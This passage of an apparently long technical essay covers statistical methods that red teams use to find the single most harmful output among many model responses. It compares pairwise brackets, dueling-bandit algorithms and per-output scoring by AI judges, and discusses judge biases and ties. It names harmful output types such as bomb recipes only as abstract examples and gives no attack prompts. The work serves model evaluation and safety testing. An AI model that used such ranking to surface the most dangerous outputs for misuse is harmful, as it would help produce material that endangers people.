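A simple bracket with early stopping therefore needs at most three times as many comparisons as the best possible procedure. At one cent per comparison, it would cost about $134. With a judge at p = 0.45, even the formula's 149,000 comparisons would cost about $1,490. Repeating comparisons can make up for a poor judge, but using a better judge is often cheaper.

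### Why no procedure can avoid this cost

The proof of the lower bound uses two pools of outputs that are hard to tell apart. In the first, output W is the most harmful and another output, X, ranks somewhere below it. In the second, X is the most harmful and the other outputs keep their order. To be right about both pools, a procedure has to pick W in the first and X in the second.

The two pools differ only in how X compares with the outputs that rank above it in the first pool, so only those comparisons can help tell the pools apart. The procedure must therefore make enough of them to detect whether X is the most harmful output.

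X could be any of the n − 1 outputs other than W. Each comparison helps with only one of them, the milder output in the pair. If the procedure makes m comparisons on average, at least one output therefore gets no more than m/(n−1) useful ones. Each useful comparison adds D to the evidence, and a standard inequality shows that the chance of error on one of the two pools is at least ¼·exp(−m·D/(n−1)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the proven minimum. The argument covers every possible procedure because it uses only the amount of information in the answers.

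### Fewer rounds

Time can matter as much as cost. A round is a batch of comparisons that the team can send out together because none depends on another's result. A bracket with fixed votes needs ten rounds for 1,000 outputs. Chen and colleagues note that, with enough machines, the waiting time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time one comparison takes. Early stopping saves comparisons but adds rounds, because the team must see the judge's last answer before deciding whether to ask again. Asking in batches of about five would be a reasonable compromise.

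Feige and colleagues studied a stricter version in which each team plays at most one game a day. They place the teams on a tree and repeatedly let each parent play its two children, with the winner moving up. This takes on the order of log(n/δ) days and still only a linear number of games. Red-teamers don't face that limit, because they can put the same text in a hundred comparisons at once.

Without the limit, even fewer rounds are enough. Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu (2018), in *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model*, assume a judge that is right two thirds of the time. For 1,000 outputs, their method works roughly as follows:

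1. Draw about 100 outputs at random, and about ten from among those.
2. Compare all pairs of the ten, many times each, to find their worst.
3. Compare the 100 with that output, keep those that beat it, and find the worst of these by comparing all pairs again. It should be among the ten or so worst in the whole pool.
4. Compare the whole pool with this reference and drop the outputs that lose. Repeat with more votes for each output that remains.
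5. Compare all pairs of the few survivors.

As the pool shrinks, the method can collect more votes on each remaining output while keeping the total number of comparisons proportional to n. The number of rounds is a constant plus log*(n), which is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach zero or less. With base 2, log*(n) is 5 for a thousand outputs and 6 for a billion. The method therefore needs nine rounds for a thousand outputs, which is hardly better than the bracket's ten, but only ten rounds for a billion, where a bracket needs thirty. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also prove that with a constant number of rounds, the number of comparisons per output must grow with the pool, though extremely slowly. This growth is due to the judge's mistakes, since four rounds and a linear number of comparisons are enough when the judge is infallible, according to *Parallel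 Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* (2016).

Running all the comparisons in one round is a bad idea. In *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, Zhu and colleagues show that a plan fixed in advance needs on the order of n² comparisons for n outputs, because the team can't know which pairs will matter. A pool of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, and one vote on each pair is still not enough.

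Chen and colleagues offer a one-round method that needs fewer comparisons, in which each candidate meets a number of random opponents and the one with the highest win rate wins. This works well when good candidates clearly stand out on average, but badly for finding a single worst output when the judge errs with a fixed probability p. The second-worst output usually loses to the worst but beats every other output just as often as the worst does, so with 1,000 outputs and p = 0.3 their true win rates differ by only 0.0004. By the bound that Chen and colleagues prove, telling them apart would take hundreds of millions of comparisons per output.

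### What the guarantee assumes

The formula of Zhu and colleagues requires one fixed p, but the bracket does not. Feige and colleagues let the error rate vary between comparisons, as long as it never exceeds a ceiling below ½. Easy pairs are therefore harmless, but a very close pair has a gap near zero, which puts the error rate so near ½ that no useful ceiling exists. Real pools contain pairs with very unequal gaps. Chen and colleagues require the judge to beat chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, and they call this requirement "somewhat restricted and non-robust".

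The judge also must not repeat the same error each time it is asked. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), which uses the same majority argument for a different problem, requires each answer to be right with a probability above one half given all previous questions and answers. An average accuracy of 70% doesn't establish this, because a judge with persistent errors can have the same average. Chen and colleagues get varied answers from the model's own randomness, from different prompts or from different models. Varied answers are necessary here, but most of them can still be wrong.

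Finally, the outputs must have a true order that the judge's answers tend to follow. If the judge usually finds A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, more votes only make each result more certain, and the winner of the bracket depends on the draw.

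## How near-ties and cycles change the number of comparisons

When the judge errs more often on pairs of similarly harmful outputs, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons a search needs depends on how many outputs are almost as harmful as the worst one and on how the team divides its comparisons between easy and hard pairs.

Computer scientists study that division under the name "dueling bandits". The term comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best. In the dueling version, the gambler sees only which of two machines did better and uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, classify the field's methods mainly by what each method assumes about the process behind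 the answers. Much of the field tries to limit losses during learning, since every bad result a search engine shows a user counts as a loss. A red team with a finished pool only needs to identify the most harmful output by the end.

### What a near-tie costs

Suppose a team wants to show that W, the worst output in its pool, beats some rival more than half the time. As with any majority vote, it needs a number of votes proportional to ln(1/δ)/gap². Doing this for every rival takes on the order of

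ln(1/δ) · Σ 1/gap²

comparisons, where the sum runs over all outputs except W and each gap is the one between that output and W.

In an example pool of 100 outputs, W beats each of 90 rivals 70% of the time, a gap of 0.2, and each of the other nine 52% of the time, a gap of 0.02. The team accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

| Rivals | Gap | 1/gap² for each | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
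| 90 milder outputs | 0.2 | 25 | 6,700 |
| 9 near-ties | 0.02 | 2,500 | 67,400 |
| All 99 | | | 74,100 |

The nine near-ties take 91% of the comparisons. If all 99 rivals had a gap of 0.2, the total would be about 7,400.

These figures leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to how the comparisons are distributed than to the total number. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, prove a lower bound without unknown constants. For this pool, the bound is about 20,000 comparisons on average, if no output beats any of the 99 more clearly than W does. It applies to any procedure that would be equally reliable on every pool with a Condorcet winner.

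The team doesn't know in advance which output is W or how large the gaps are. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an algorithm that works without this information and adds only a slowly growing term to the formula. It works in rounds, with a threshold that starts at ½ and halves each round. In each round it finds an output that is close to the worst, compares the remaining outputs with it, and discards those that trail W by more than the threshold. In the example, the 90 milder outputs should be gone by the third round, when the threshold is 0.125. The near-ties can survive until the sixth, when it is about 0.016.

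The algorithm relies on two assumptions about the judge. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The stochastic triangle inequality means that the gap between A and C is no larger than the sum of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both assumptions.

### Accepting a near-worst output, or the worst ten

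A team that would accept any of the top ten outputs can avoid most of these comparisons by settling for an ε-maximum. To do this, it stops the rounds once the threshold falls to ε and returns the current reference output. Each rival then adds at most about 1/ε² to the sum, so the formula for the number of comparisons becomes ln(1/δ) · Σ 1/max(gap, ε)². With ε = 0.05, the total falls from 74,000 to about 17,500.

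Falahatgar and colleagues reach the same goal with a knockout tournament. Each match ends when one output is clearly ahead or when the votes reach a cap, so a match between two equal outputs can't go on indefinitely. As in the schedule of Feige and colleagues, later rounds are more precise, and the losses allowed across the rounds add up to ε. The tournament needs on the order of n·ln(1/δ)/ε² comparisons for n outputs, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

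That constant is large. For 100 outputs with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the expression gives 120,000, but the caps on all the matches add up to about 5.5 million votes. Matches between clearly different outputs end long before the cap. But most first-round matches in the example pair two of the 90 milder outputs, which may be nearly tied, so a bracket can waste many votes deciding which of two mild outputs is slightly more harmful.

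Finding the worst ten outputs, in no particular order, can take far fewer comparisons than finding the single worst. The number needed now depends on how far each output is from the cutoff between tenth and eleventh place. In the example, the cutoff falls between the near-ties and the milder outputs, and the gap across it is about 0.18 if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. With that gap, *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection* gives a lower bound of about 9,000 comparisons and an upper bound of about 23,000 for its algorithm, both up to constant factors.

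Asking for the worst five would be a bad idea here because the cutoff would fall among the near-ties, and if some of those are exactly equal, no number of comparisons can determine which belong in the top five. Since a team rarely knows where the natural break is, it should combine a top-k list with a tolerance. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* does this by accepting any set of k outputs in which each member beats every excluded output with probability at least ½ − ε. A simple method picks a random output as a pivot, sorts the others into "worse", "milder" and "too close to call", and then continues with whichever pile contains the cutoff. In simulations, this method usually took fewer comparisons than a second algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee, except when k was 1 or 2.

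Both methods also worked on data that break their assumptions. The paper tests them on votes from an Irish election with 12 candidates and on preferences among 28 web pages, and neither dataset is strongly transitive. Every run returned a correct answer, as judged by average win rates.

For most red-teaming, a near-worst output or a short list is probably enough, because the team has to fix whatever lets the model write bomb recipes at all. The short list is safer when the judge can't tell real recipes from fakes. An expert who reads a list of ten can notice that only one recipe would work, whereas a search for a near-worst output might return one of the other nine. The list fails if there are more convincing fakes than places on it.

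### Ruling out an output through its strongest opponent

The sum over W's rivals applies when the team rules out each output by comparing it with W. The team can also rule out an output after a clear loss to any other opponent, because a Condorcet winner loses to no other output. Saad and colleagues work out how much this helps.

Suppose the most harmful output, W, is a bomb recipe in dry academic prose. Ninety other outputs are usable instructions for lesser crimes, and nine are violent rants that contain no instructions. The judge is right 70% of the time on every pair except those between W and a rant. It overrates the harm of violent language, so it picks W over a rant only 52% of the time. The rants are therefore W's near-ties, although they are the least harmful outputs in the pool.

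Comparing a rant with W uses more votes than necessary. Any of the 90 sets of instructions beats the rant by a gap of 0.2, which takes a hundredth as many votes to establish as W's win over it. If the team knew a strong opponent for every output, the total would fall from 74,000 comparisons to 99 × 25 × ln(1/δ), or about 7,400.

The saving depends on some output that W barely beats losing clearly to another output. This can't happen under strong stochastic transitivity, and so can't happen in the Bradley–Terry model, because W is at least as likely as any other opponent to beat a given output. In those cases, the 74,000 figure still holds.

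#### Exploration and certification

The team doesn't start with a list of strong opponents, and finding them costs comparisons too. Saad and colleagues therefore split the cost in two. For a pool of K outputs, let sᵢ be the number of opponents that beat output i by at least gapᵢ. Up to logarithmic factors, the two parts are

certification: ln(1/δ) · Σ 1/gapᵢ²

exploration: Σ K/(sᵢ·gapᵢ²) + ln(1/δ) · max K/(sᵢ·gapᵢ²).

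Exploration comparisons find an opponent that beats output i, and certification comparisons confirm that output i really loses to it. If sᵢ of the K outputs are strong opponents for output i, a random pick is one of them with probability sᵢ/K, so the team has to try about K/sᵢ opponents, with about 1/gapᵢ² votes on each. The extra factor ln(1/δ) applies only to the output for which exploration is hardest.

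In the example, the second-worst output loses only to W, so exploration takes 100/(1 × 0.04), or 2,500 comparisons. The output in eleventh place loses to ten others and needs 250. All 99 together take about 13,000, and the hardest output adds another 7,500. With certification, the total is about 28,000, well above 7,400 but less than half of 74,000.

A team can also use weaker opponents if they are more common, which means fewer comparisons for exploration but more for certification. The bound that Saad and colleagues prove uses the best compromise between the two, or the direct sum over W's rivals if that is lower, and their algorithm doesn't require that compromise as an input. When δ is very small, it is worth searching longer for a strong opponent, because ln(1/δ) multiplies the number of comparisons needed to certify each output.

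#### The elimination algorithm

The algorithm starts with a modest budget and proceeds as follows:

1. For each remaining output, search the whole pool for an opponent that beats it clearly, and measure by how much.
2. Estimate a low point among the same output's gaps against the other remaining outputs, somewhere between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter.
3. Add the two numbers to get a score, counting the first only if it is negative. Discard the eighth of the outputs with the lowest scores.
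4. Repeat until one output remains.
5. Accept it if direct comparisons show that it beats every other output, or if even the best of the discarded outputs had a clearly negative score in every round. Otherwise double the budget and start again.

The second step protects W. If W is nearly tied with another output, the search for its strongest opponent gives a number near zero, which noise can make negative. W still clearly beats most outputs, so its low point normally stays positive. Many other outputs have a negative low point, because in any group at least a quarter of the members lose to or tie with at least a quarter of the group.

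The second way of accepting the result is to show that every output except W lost to some other output, and infer that W is the winner without checking W itself. This inference is valid only if a Condorcet winner exists.

#### Why both costs are necessary

Saad and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For certification, any reliable procedure needs on average at least ¼·ln(1/(4δ))·Σ 1/gapᵢ² comparisons, where gapᵢ here is the gap to output i's strongest opponent. For exploration, the proof rearranges the judge's preferences so that each output keeps the same set of losses but the opponents that beat it can't be predicted. The procedure then has to search for those opponents, which is like looking for a few biased coins in a large bag.

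Together, the two bounds match the number of comparisons the algorithm makes up to logarithmic factors, but only for the least favourable arrangement, and a particular pool may need fewer. The bounds also describe unlucky runs rather than average ones. An earlier method by Karnin makes fewer comparisons on average when δ is extremely small. However, Saad and colleagues prove that with probability at least δ a run can take up to K times more comparisons than that average suggests, so a team with a fixed budget is safer planning for an unlucky run.

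In simulations with 64 outputs, the new algorithm needed fewer comparisons than one that relies on W's own gaps. Karnin's method was sometimes competitive at this size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the pool grew from 100 to 900. All the pools were artificial, with many exact ties and a few informative pairs. Saad and colleagues also rescaled each method's budget because the constants from the proofs were too conservative. As written, the elimination procedure certifies nothing for 100 outputs until its budget reaches about 27,600 comparisons, which would use up much of the saving in the example with the rants.

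Gharat and colleagues also account for the price of a comparison. They have in mind models that cost different amounts to run, but a red team has a similar problem because judging two long outputs costs more than judging two short ones. In their lower bound, each losing output is matched with the opponent that provides the most evidence per dollar, and their algorithm reaches this bound as δ goes to zero. The algorithm suits a handful of candidates better than a large pool because it compares every pair at least √t times in its first t comparisons. With 100 outputs there are 4,950 pairs, so it would spread about 24 million comparisons evenly over them before it could concentrate on the useful pairs.

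### Cycles below the top

Cycles among the milder outputs are not a problem in principle. Gharat and colleagues found a cycle in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models. On a task with images, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three. The existence of a Condorcet winner was the only one of the usual assumptions that held in every data set they tested. This is encouraging, but a winner among a few models has to beat far fewer rivals than a winner among 3,000 outputs.

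Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, show that a knockout method can tolerate such cycles while using only a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the pool. One output starts as champion and faces the winner of a small group, then the winner of a group twice as large, with the groups doubling in size until the last contains half the pool. As in any bracket, whether W wins depends only on the matches it plays.

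The number of comparisons depends on the smallest gap between any two outputs, including those that have no chance of winning. Each match continues until one side is clearly ahead, so a match between two equally harmless refusals might never end. If the team knows a lower limit for the gaps between W and its rivals, it can prevent this by capping the votes in each match. But with a limit of 0.02 for the pool of 100, the formula gives about 750,000 comparisons, ten times the sum over W's rivals.

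### When no output beats all the others

A cycle at the top is more serious. Suppose three experts judge a poison recipe (A), a phishing kit (B) and a stalking guide (C). One ranks them A, B, C from worst to mildest, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each expert is consistent, but a majority finds A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Researchers then need another definition of the winner. The Copeland winner is the output that beats the most others. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the rest of the pool. The next table shows two judges who differ only in how they compare A with C.

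| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Average win rates of A, B and C | Condorcet | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle | 55% | 95% | 55% | 55%, 70%, 25% | A | A | B |
| Cycle | 55% | 95% | 45% | 50%, 70%, 30% | none | three-way tie | B |

B is the Borda winner in both rows because it beats C so heavily, even though in the first row the judge finds A worse than B more often than not. Borda makes sense if a lopsided win indicates much greater severity, and Copeland makes sense if the size of a win reflects little more than how easy the pair was to compare. All three definitions pick the same output when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but they can easily differ otherwise. In the preference data tested in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of cases.

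*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that adding identical copies of a candidate can change the Borda or Copeland winner. This matters particularly for red teams because automated red-teaming keeps rewriting its best prompts, so its pools are likely to contain many near-copies. If the pool in the second row contained ten copies of A instead of one, C would rise from last place to first by average win rate, because it beats A slightly more than half the time. Two copies of A would be enough to make C the Copeland winner. A team that uses either definition should remove near-duplicates first.

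Copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of outputs that wins at least half the time against any single output. In the second row, Copeland gives a tie, Borda chooses B, and the von Neumann winner is 82% A, 9% B and 9% C. A red team in this position should probably give all three outputs to an expert.

Finding a Copeland winner can also take many comparisons. One clear loss shows that an output is not a Condorcet winner, but a Copeland winner may lose several times, so the team has to count wins. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) proves that some pools of n outputs require on the order of n²·ln(1/δ)/(f·gap²) comparisons, where the winner beats about n/2 + f others. If the best of 100 outputs beats only 55, this is 20 times the n·ln(1/δ)/gap² that a search for a Condorcet winner needs when all the gaps are equal. According to *Copeland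 Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), an algorithm designed for Condorcet winners can fail to find a Copeland winner when there is no Condorcet winner, because it only looks for evidence that each output loses to some other output.

### Duel-Evolve: choosing pairs in practice

Most of these algorithms are designed to make a proof work. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical method, which uses a language model both to write candidate answers and to compare them. The method searches for good answers to maths and programming problems, but its way of choosing pairs would also work for finding harmful outputs.

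Duel-Evolve fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons so far. It describes each candidate's estimated quality, and the uncertainty in that estimate, with a normal distribution. It chooses the next pairs by Thompson sampling, which draws one random value from each candidate's distribution and pairs the candidates with the highest draws.

A red team would estimate severity instead of quality. Suppose output A has an estimated severity of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, B has 1.9 with 0.5, and C has 0.5 with 0.3. B's draw exceeds A's about 43% of the time, and C's almost never does. Comparisons therefore go mainly to A and B, where they can still change the result. Duel-Evolve also stops comparing a candidate once its plausible range lies entirely below the leader's, but keeps the candidate's past results in the model.

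The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and the method discards the pair if the two answers conflict. This removes votes that depend only on position. Suppose the judge picks the better candidate 52% of the time, a gap of 0.02, and its errors are independent. The method then discards about half of the pairs of answers, and the better candidate wins 54% of the rest. The evidence per comparison is about the same as it would be without discarding any.

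On 150 maths problems, Duel-Evolve reached 94% accuracy with a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, more than 20 percentage points above the best alternative. On 99 programming problems, it solved 37% with a larger Gemma model, at least 12 points more than the other iterative methods. Most of the gain on the maths problems seems to come from writing new candidates based on the best old ones. When Karlekar and colleagues used the same kind of comparisons only to choose from a fixed set of answers, they did about as well on maths as they would have by taking the most common answer. This much less impressive result is the more relevant one for a red team with a finished pool. Choosing from a fixed set did relatively better on the programming problems.

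Duel-Evolve offers no failure probability δ. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest estimate, even if the runner-up is nearly tied. It also assumes that a single scale of quality explains all the judge's answers, so it would assign severities even to outputs that form a cycle. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which looks for the best prompt instead of the best answer, doesn't make that assumption. It estimates each pair's win rate separately and aims for a Condorcet or Copeland winner, but comparing two prompts then gives no information about a third.

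Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method will amplify a judge's systematic biases, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. In red-teaming, a judge that overrates alarming language would place alarmingly worded outputs at the top of the ranking, and Thompson sampling would then use most of the comparisons to find the worst of them.

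## The case for scoring each output separately

A search by comparison can take thousands of judgements and still not show whether the winning output is harmful. Scoring takes one judgement per output. A team can request all the scores at once, because none depends on another, and can keep using them when it adds outputs to the pool. It can also check each score against a fixed threshold, as Angell and colleagues did when they counted StrongREJECT scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

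Comparisons rank outputs, but they can't replace a threshold. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) rank AI models by comparing their answers and point out that the top model may still be bad at the task, because all the models may fail it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies AI judges that grade mathematics, likewise treats scoring as the right format when a result needs an absolute meaning, as a student's grade does. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), scoring one answer at a time also reduces the bias that can arise when a judge picks from several options.

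The highest score in a large pool needs a second check. Suppose 1,000 outputs all have a true severity of 6 on a ten-point scale, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The highest score will then be about 7.9 on average, purely by luck. A team that wants to know whether its worst output exceeds 7.5 should score that output again several times and ignore the original score. Even then, the result depends on how reliably the judge applies the threshold, which matters most when the team wants to prove something about the model's failure rate.

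### How much a score adds to a win or a loss

Suppose the judge estimates each output's severity with a random error of standard deviation σ, which is the same whether it scores or compares. When it scores, it reports the estimate itself, but when it compares, it reports only which of two estimates is higher. A team can work out the winner from two scores and also see how far apart they are. A comparison leaves out that gap, so scores of 9 and 4 give the same winner as scores of 9 and 8.9.

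For two nearly equal outputs, knowing only the winner preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the Fisher information in the difference between their scores. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, so two scores are worth about 1.6 comparisons. Scoring saves no judge calls for a single pair, because two scores take two calls.

Scoring each output separately takes fewer judge calls because a team can reuse scores across a pool. It can score one reference output many times to estimate its severity precisely. Each score of another output then contains only that output's error, with variance σ². A comparison with the reference contains a fresh error for both outputs, with variance 2σ², and loses a further 36% of the information because the judge reports only a winner. One score therefore gives as much information as 2 × π/2 = π comparisons, or about three.

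But the judge may well be more accurate when it compares. With two recipes side by side, for example, it can notice that one of them leaves out a step. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, give a condition for when this is enough. Let σ_abs be the error in one score and σ_comp the error in the judge's direct impression of the difference between two outputs. One comparison then orders a pair more reliably than two scores do if

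σ_comp < √2 · σ_abs.

This condition is for one comparison against two scores. If the team has a well-measured reference and pays per call, comparing near-ties is better only when σ_comp is below about 0.8 · σ_abs. With equal errors, σ_comp would be 1.41 · σ_abs, so reading the outputs side by side would have to reduce the error by about 44%.

Zhao and colleagues also argue from learning theory that the number of examples needed to reach a ranking error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for comparisons and 1/ε² for scores. This can't be a general advantage, because with a noisy judge, the number of votes needed to tell two outputs apart also grows with the inverse square of the gap between them.

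### Ties at the top of the scale

The calculation above assumes that the judge can report its impression exactly. Real judges round their scores, which is most damaging at the top of the scale, where the search has to distinguish between outputs.

Asking for finer scores doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Direct comparison picked the answer favoured by the reference labels in 78.5% of 3,662 tied pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 66% when the two answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart.

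Across all 7,000 pairs in that test, choosing the answer with the higher score achieved 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice, while comparing the two answers directly achieved 61%. The 500 very easy pairs in the set raise both figures. In stricter tests with four answers and a limited budget, comparison didn't always help.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows more clearly that the main problem with scores is ties. Each of its 403 pairs has one response that uses a person's history appropriately and one that makes a known mistake. Five AI judges scored each response from 1 to 5. The better response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so the scores put the wrong response ahead in only about 1%. When the judges compared the responses directly, they were right 89.0% of the time and wrong 11% of the time. Comparison was more accurate overall, since scoring with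 a coin toss for ties would have been right about 81% of the time. But when two scores differed, their order was almost always correct.

One way to break ties is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that a language model judge assigns to each. The usual method keeps only the most probable score. Suppose a judge gives output A a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9, and output B a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 6. The usual method gives both outputs an 8, but the weighted averages are 8.4 for A and 7.2 for B.

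*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested such averages with four judge models on two sets of human-labelled answer pairs. Across 120 cases, covering both scoring and comparing, the average was more accurate than the most probable judgement in 92. On a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The averages scored the right answer higher in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. Extending the scale to 99 points helped less, since 20% of pairs still tied for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

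The method needs no extra calls, but the team must be able to read the judge's probabilities. A team that can't read them can ask for several scores with the judge's randomness switched on and average those. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often made the averages less accurate, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. For Llama-3.1-8B on the larger set, accuracy was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

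### Are judges more accurate when they compare?

Zhao and colleagues estimate that scoring is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing. They had experts rate 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, score the pieces and compare pairs of them. The next table gives how often the model's comparisons agreed with the experts. Its last column shows the accuracy the model's scores would have, given their estimated noise.

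| Difference in expert rating | Pairs | Right when comparing | Right from scores (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | 54.5% |

Comparing does better in every row, but the factor of 4.5 is uncertain. When the experts' rating rose by one point, the model's score rose by only 0.028 points on average. Zhao and colleagues divide by this slope to express the noise in the experts' units. Because the slope is so close to zero, small changes in it have a large effect, and a slope of 0.056 would halve the factor. The experts' ratings explained just 0.3% of the variation in the model's scores, so the true slope could easily be twice as large, or zero.

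The judge's accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the difference in quality, though it would under the Thurstone model that the estimate assumes. The noise estimated from the first row implies an accuracy of 69% in the last row, but the judge's actual accuracy there was 56.2%. That row has only 53 pairs, so some of the shortfall may be chance. If the estimate used the last row instead of the first, scoring would be only 1.4 times as noisy as comparing. The experiment is decent evidence that this judge compares better than it scores, but it did both badly.

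A more decisive judge can also be mistaken for a more accurate one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two models picked winners between answers that they scored almost alike. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict over 50 trials, and on 28% of the 29 pairs, more than a fifth did. A team that ran each comparison only once would have had no warning that a second run might reverse the result.

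The scores in that study were noisy too. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The larger of the two average differences in the study was 0.36 points. If two answers really differ by that much, and errors are normal and independent, one score for each would put them in the right order about 66% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 15 scores for each answer. Scoring can therefore reveal that two answers are close, but ordering them reliably still takes many scores.

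The study had no human labels for these pairs, so it can't show whether the judges' majority choices were right. The pairs with unstable winners might have small but real differences, as many of the tied pairs that GPT-5 compared did, or no difference. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so a preference for one position may explain some of the changed verdicts.

The evidence closest to red-teaming comes from a study of counterspeech, replies that argue against hateful posts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) used three styles of prompt to test 12 open models as judges of four qualities of a reply, including aggressiveness. They converted the models' scores into winners and ties to check scores and direct comparisons against the same expert judgements. They found no significant difference between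 the two methods, either for replies to the same post (p = 0.073) or for replies to different posts (p = 0.188).

The choice of method can still make a difference for a given judge. Four of the 12 models gave every reply a score of 1 in nearly all settings, so their scores were useless for ranking. But Qwen 2.5 72B did better by scoring than by comparing. With the simplest prompt, its scores agreed with the experts on coherence with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.35, against 0.25 for its comparisons. On aggressiveness the figures were 0.23 and 0.06. The design slightly favours scoring, because the expert judgements were themselves scores, and these were tied for about half of the pairs of replies to the same post. A judge that correctly noticed a small difference in one of those pairs would have been counted as wrong.

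### Ranking models is easier than ranking outputs

All the experiments so far in this section concern single outputs. Remeli and Hardt rank models, and their results are much more favourable to comparison. They had an AI judge compare the answers of 10 to 27 models on five benchmarks with known answers, without showing it the correct ones. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and checked the resulting ranking against the models' real accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the ranking put only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks.

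On average, comparing answers was about as good as having the judge label each one correct or incorrect, but comparison had an advantage when the judge was weak. For example, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the factual questions in SimpleQA itself. When it judged answers to them, comparison put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order and labelling put 38%. Comparison did better for three of the four weak judges. The exception was Google's gemma-3-27b-it, which labelled 91% of the attempted answers correct, but its few "incorrect" labels happened to fall mostly on the worst models.

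A red team can't expect the same benefit, because a ranking of models averages over many prompts. On one of the benchmarks, each of 12 models took part in about 5,000 comparisons. A model with a true win rate of only 52% will win more than half of 5,000 independent comparisons over 99% of the time. Even a persistent mistake on one question does little harm, because mistakes on other questions tend to cancel it out unless they keep favouring the same model. A search for the single worst output has no other questions to average over, so a persistent mistake about that output can decide the result.

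Remeli and Hardt also studied how judges choose between two equally good answers. In almost 58% of their comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect. When OpenAI's o3 judged 500 pairs, adding repeated text to the end of one answer reduced its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when exactly one answer was correct. This bias helps when ranking models, because less accurate models repeat themselves more. But at the top of a red team's pool, most pairs consist of two very harmful outputs, so features unrelated to harm may often decide the winner.

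For single outputs, Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weak judges. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate on the larger of their two sets when it compared outputs and 88.0% accurate when it scored them. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored, at 79.3% against 74.2% overall and 80.8% against 78.1% on the pairs about safety. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that large judges compare and small ones score.

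The two results are compatible. The judges in *Correct Looks Better* were weak because they didn't know the answers to the questions, and comparison was tested against giving a bare label. The small judges that Wang and colleagues tested had trouble handling two texts at once and often changed their verdict when the order of the texts changed. Rather than rely on a general rule about weak judges, a red team should test its own judge, both comparing outputs and scoring them separately, on a few dozen outputs that experts have already ranked, including some very harmful ones.

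### Scoring first and comparing afterwards

Scores are cheap and good at removing harmless outputs, while comparisons can separate outputs that tie at the top. A team can combine them:

1. Score every output once, using the average of the judge's probabilities if they are available.
2. Keep every output above a cutoff, including all those that tie at the cutoff.
3. Compare the outputs on this shortlist, for example in a bracket with early stopping.
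4. Score the winner again several times to check it against the harm threshold.

If the shortlist is short enough, human experts can audit all of it instead of relying on the judge.

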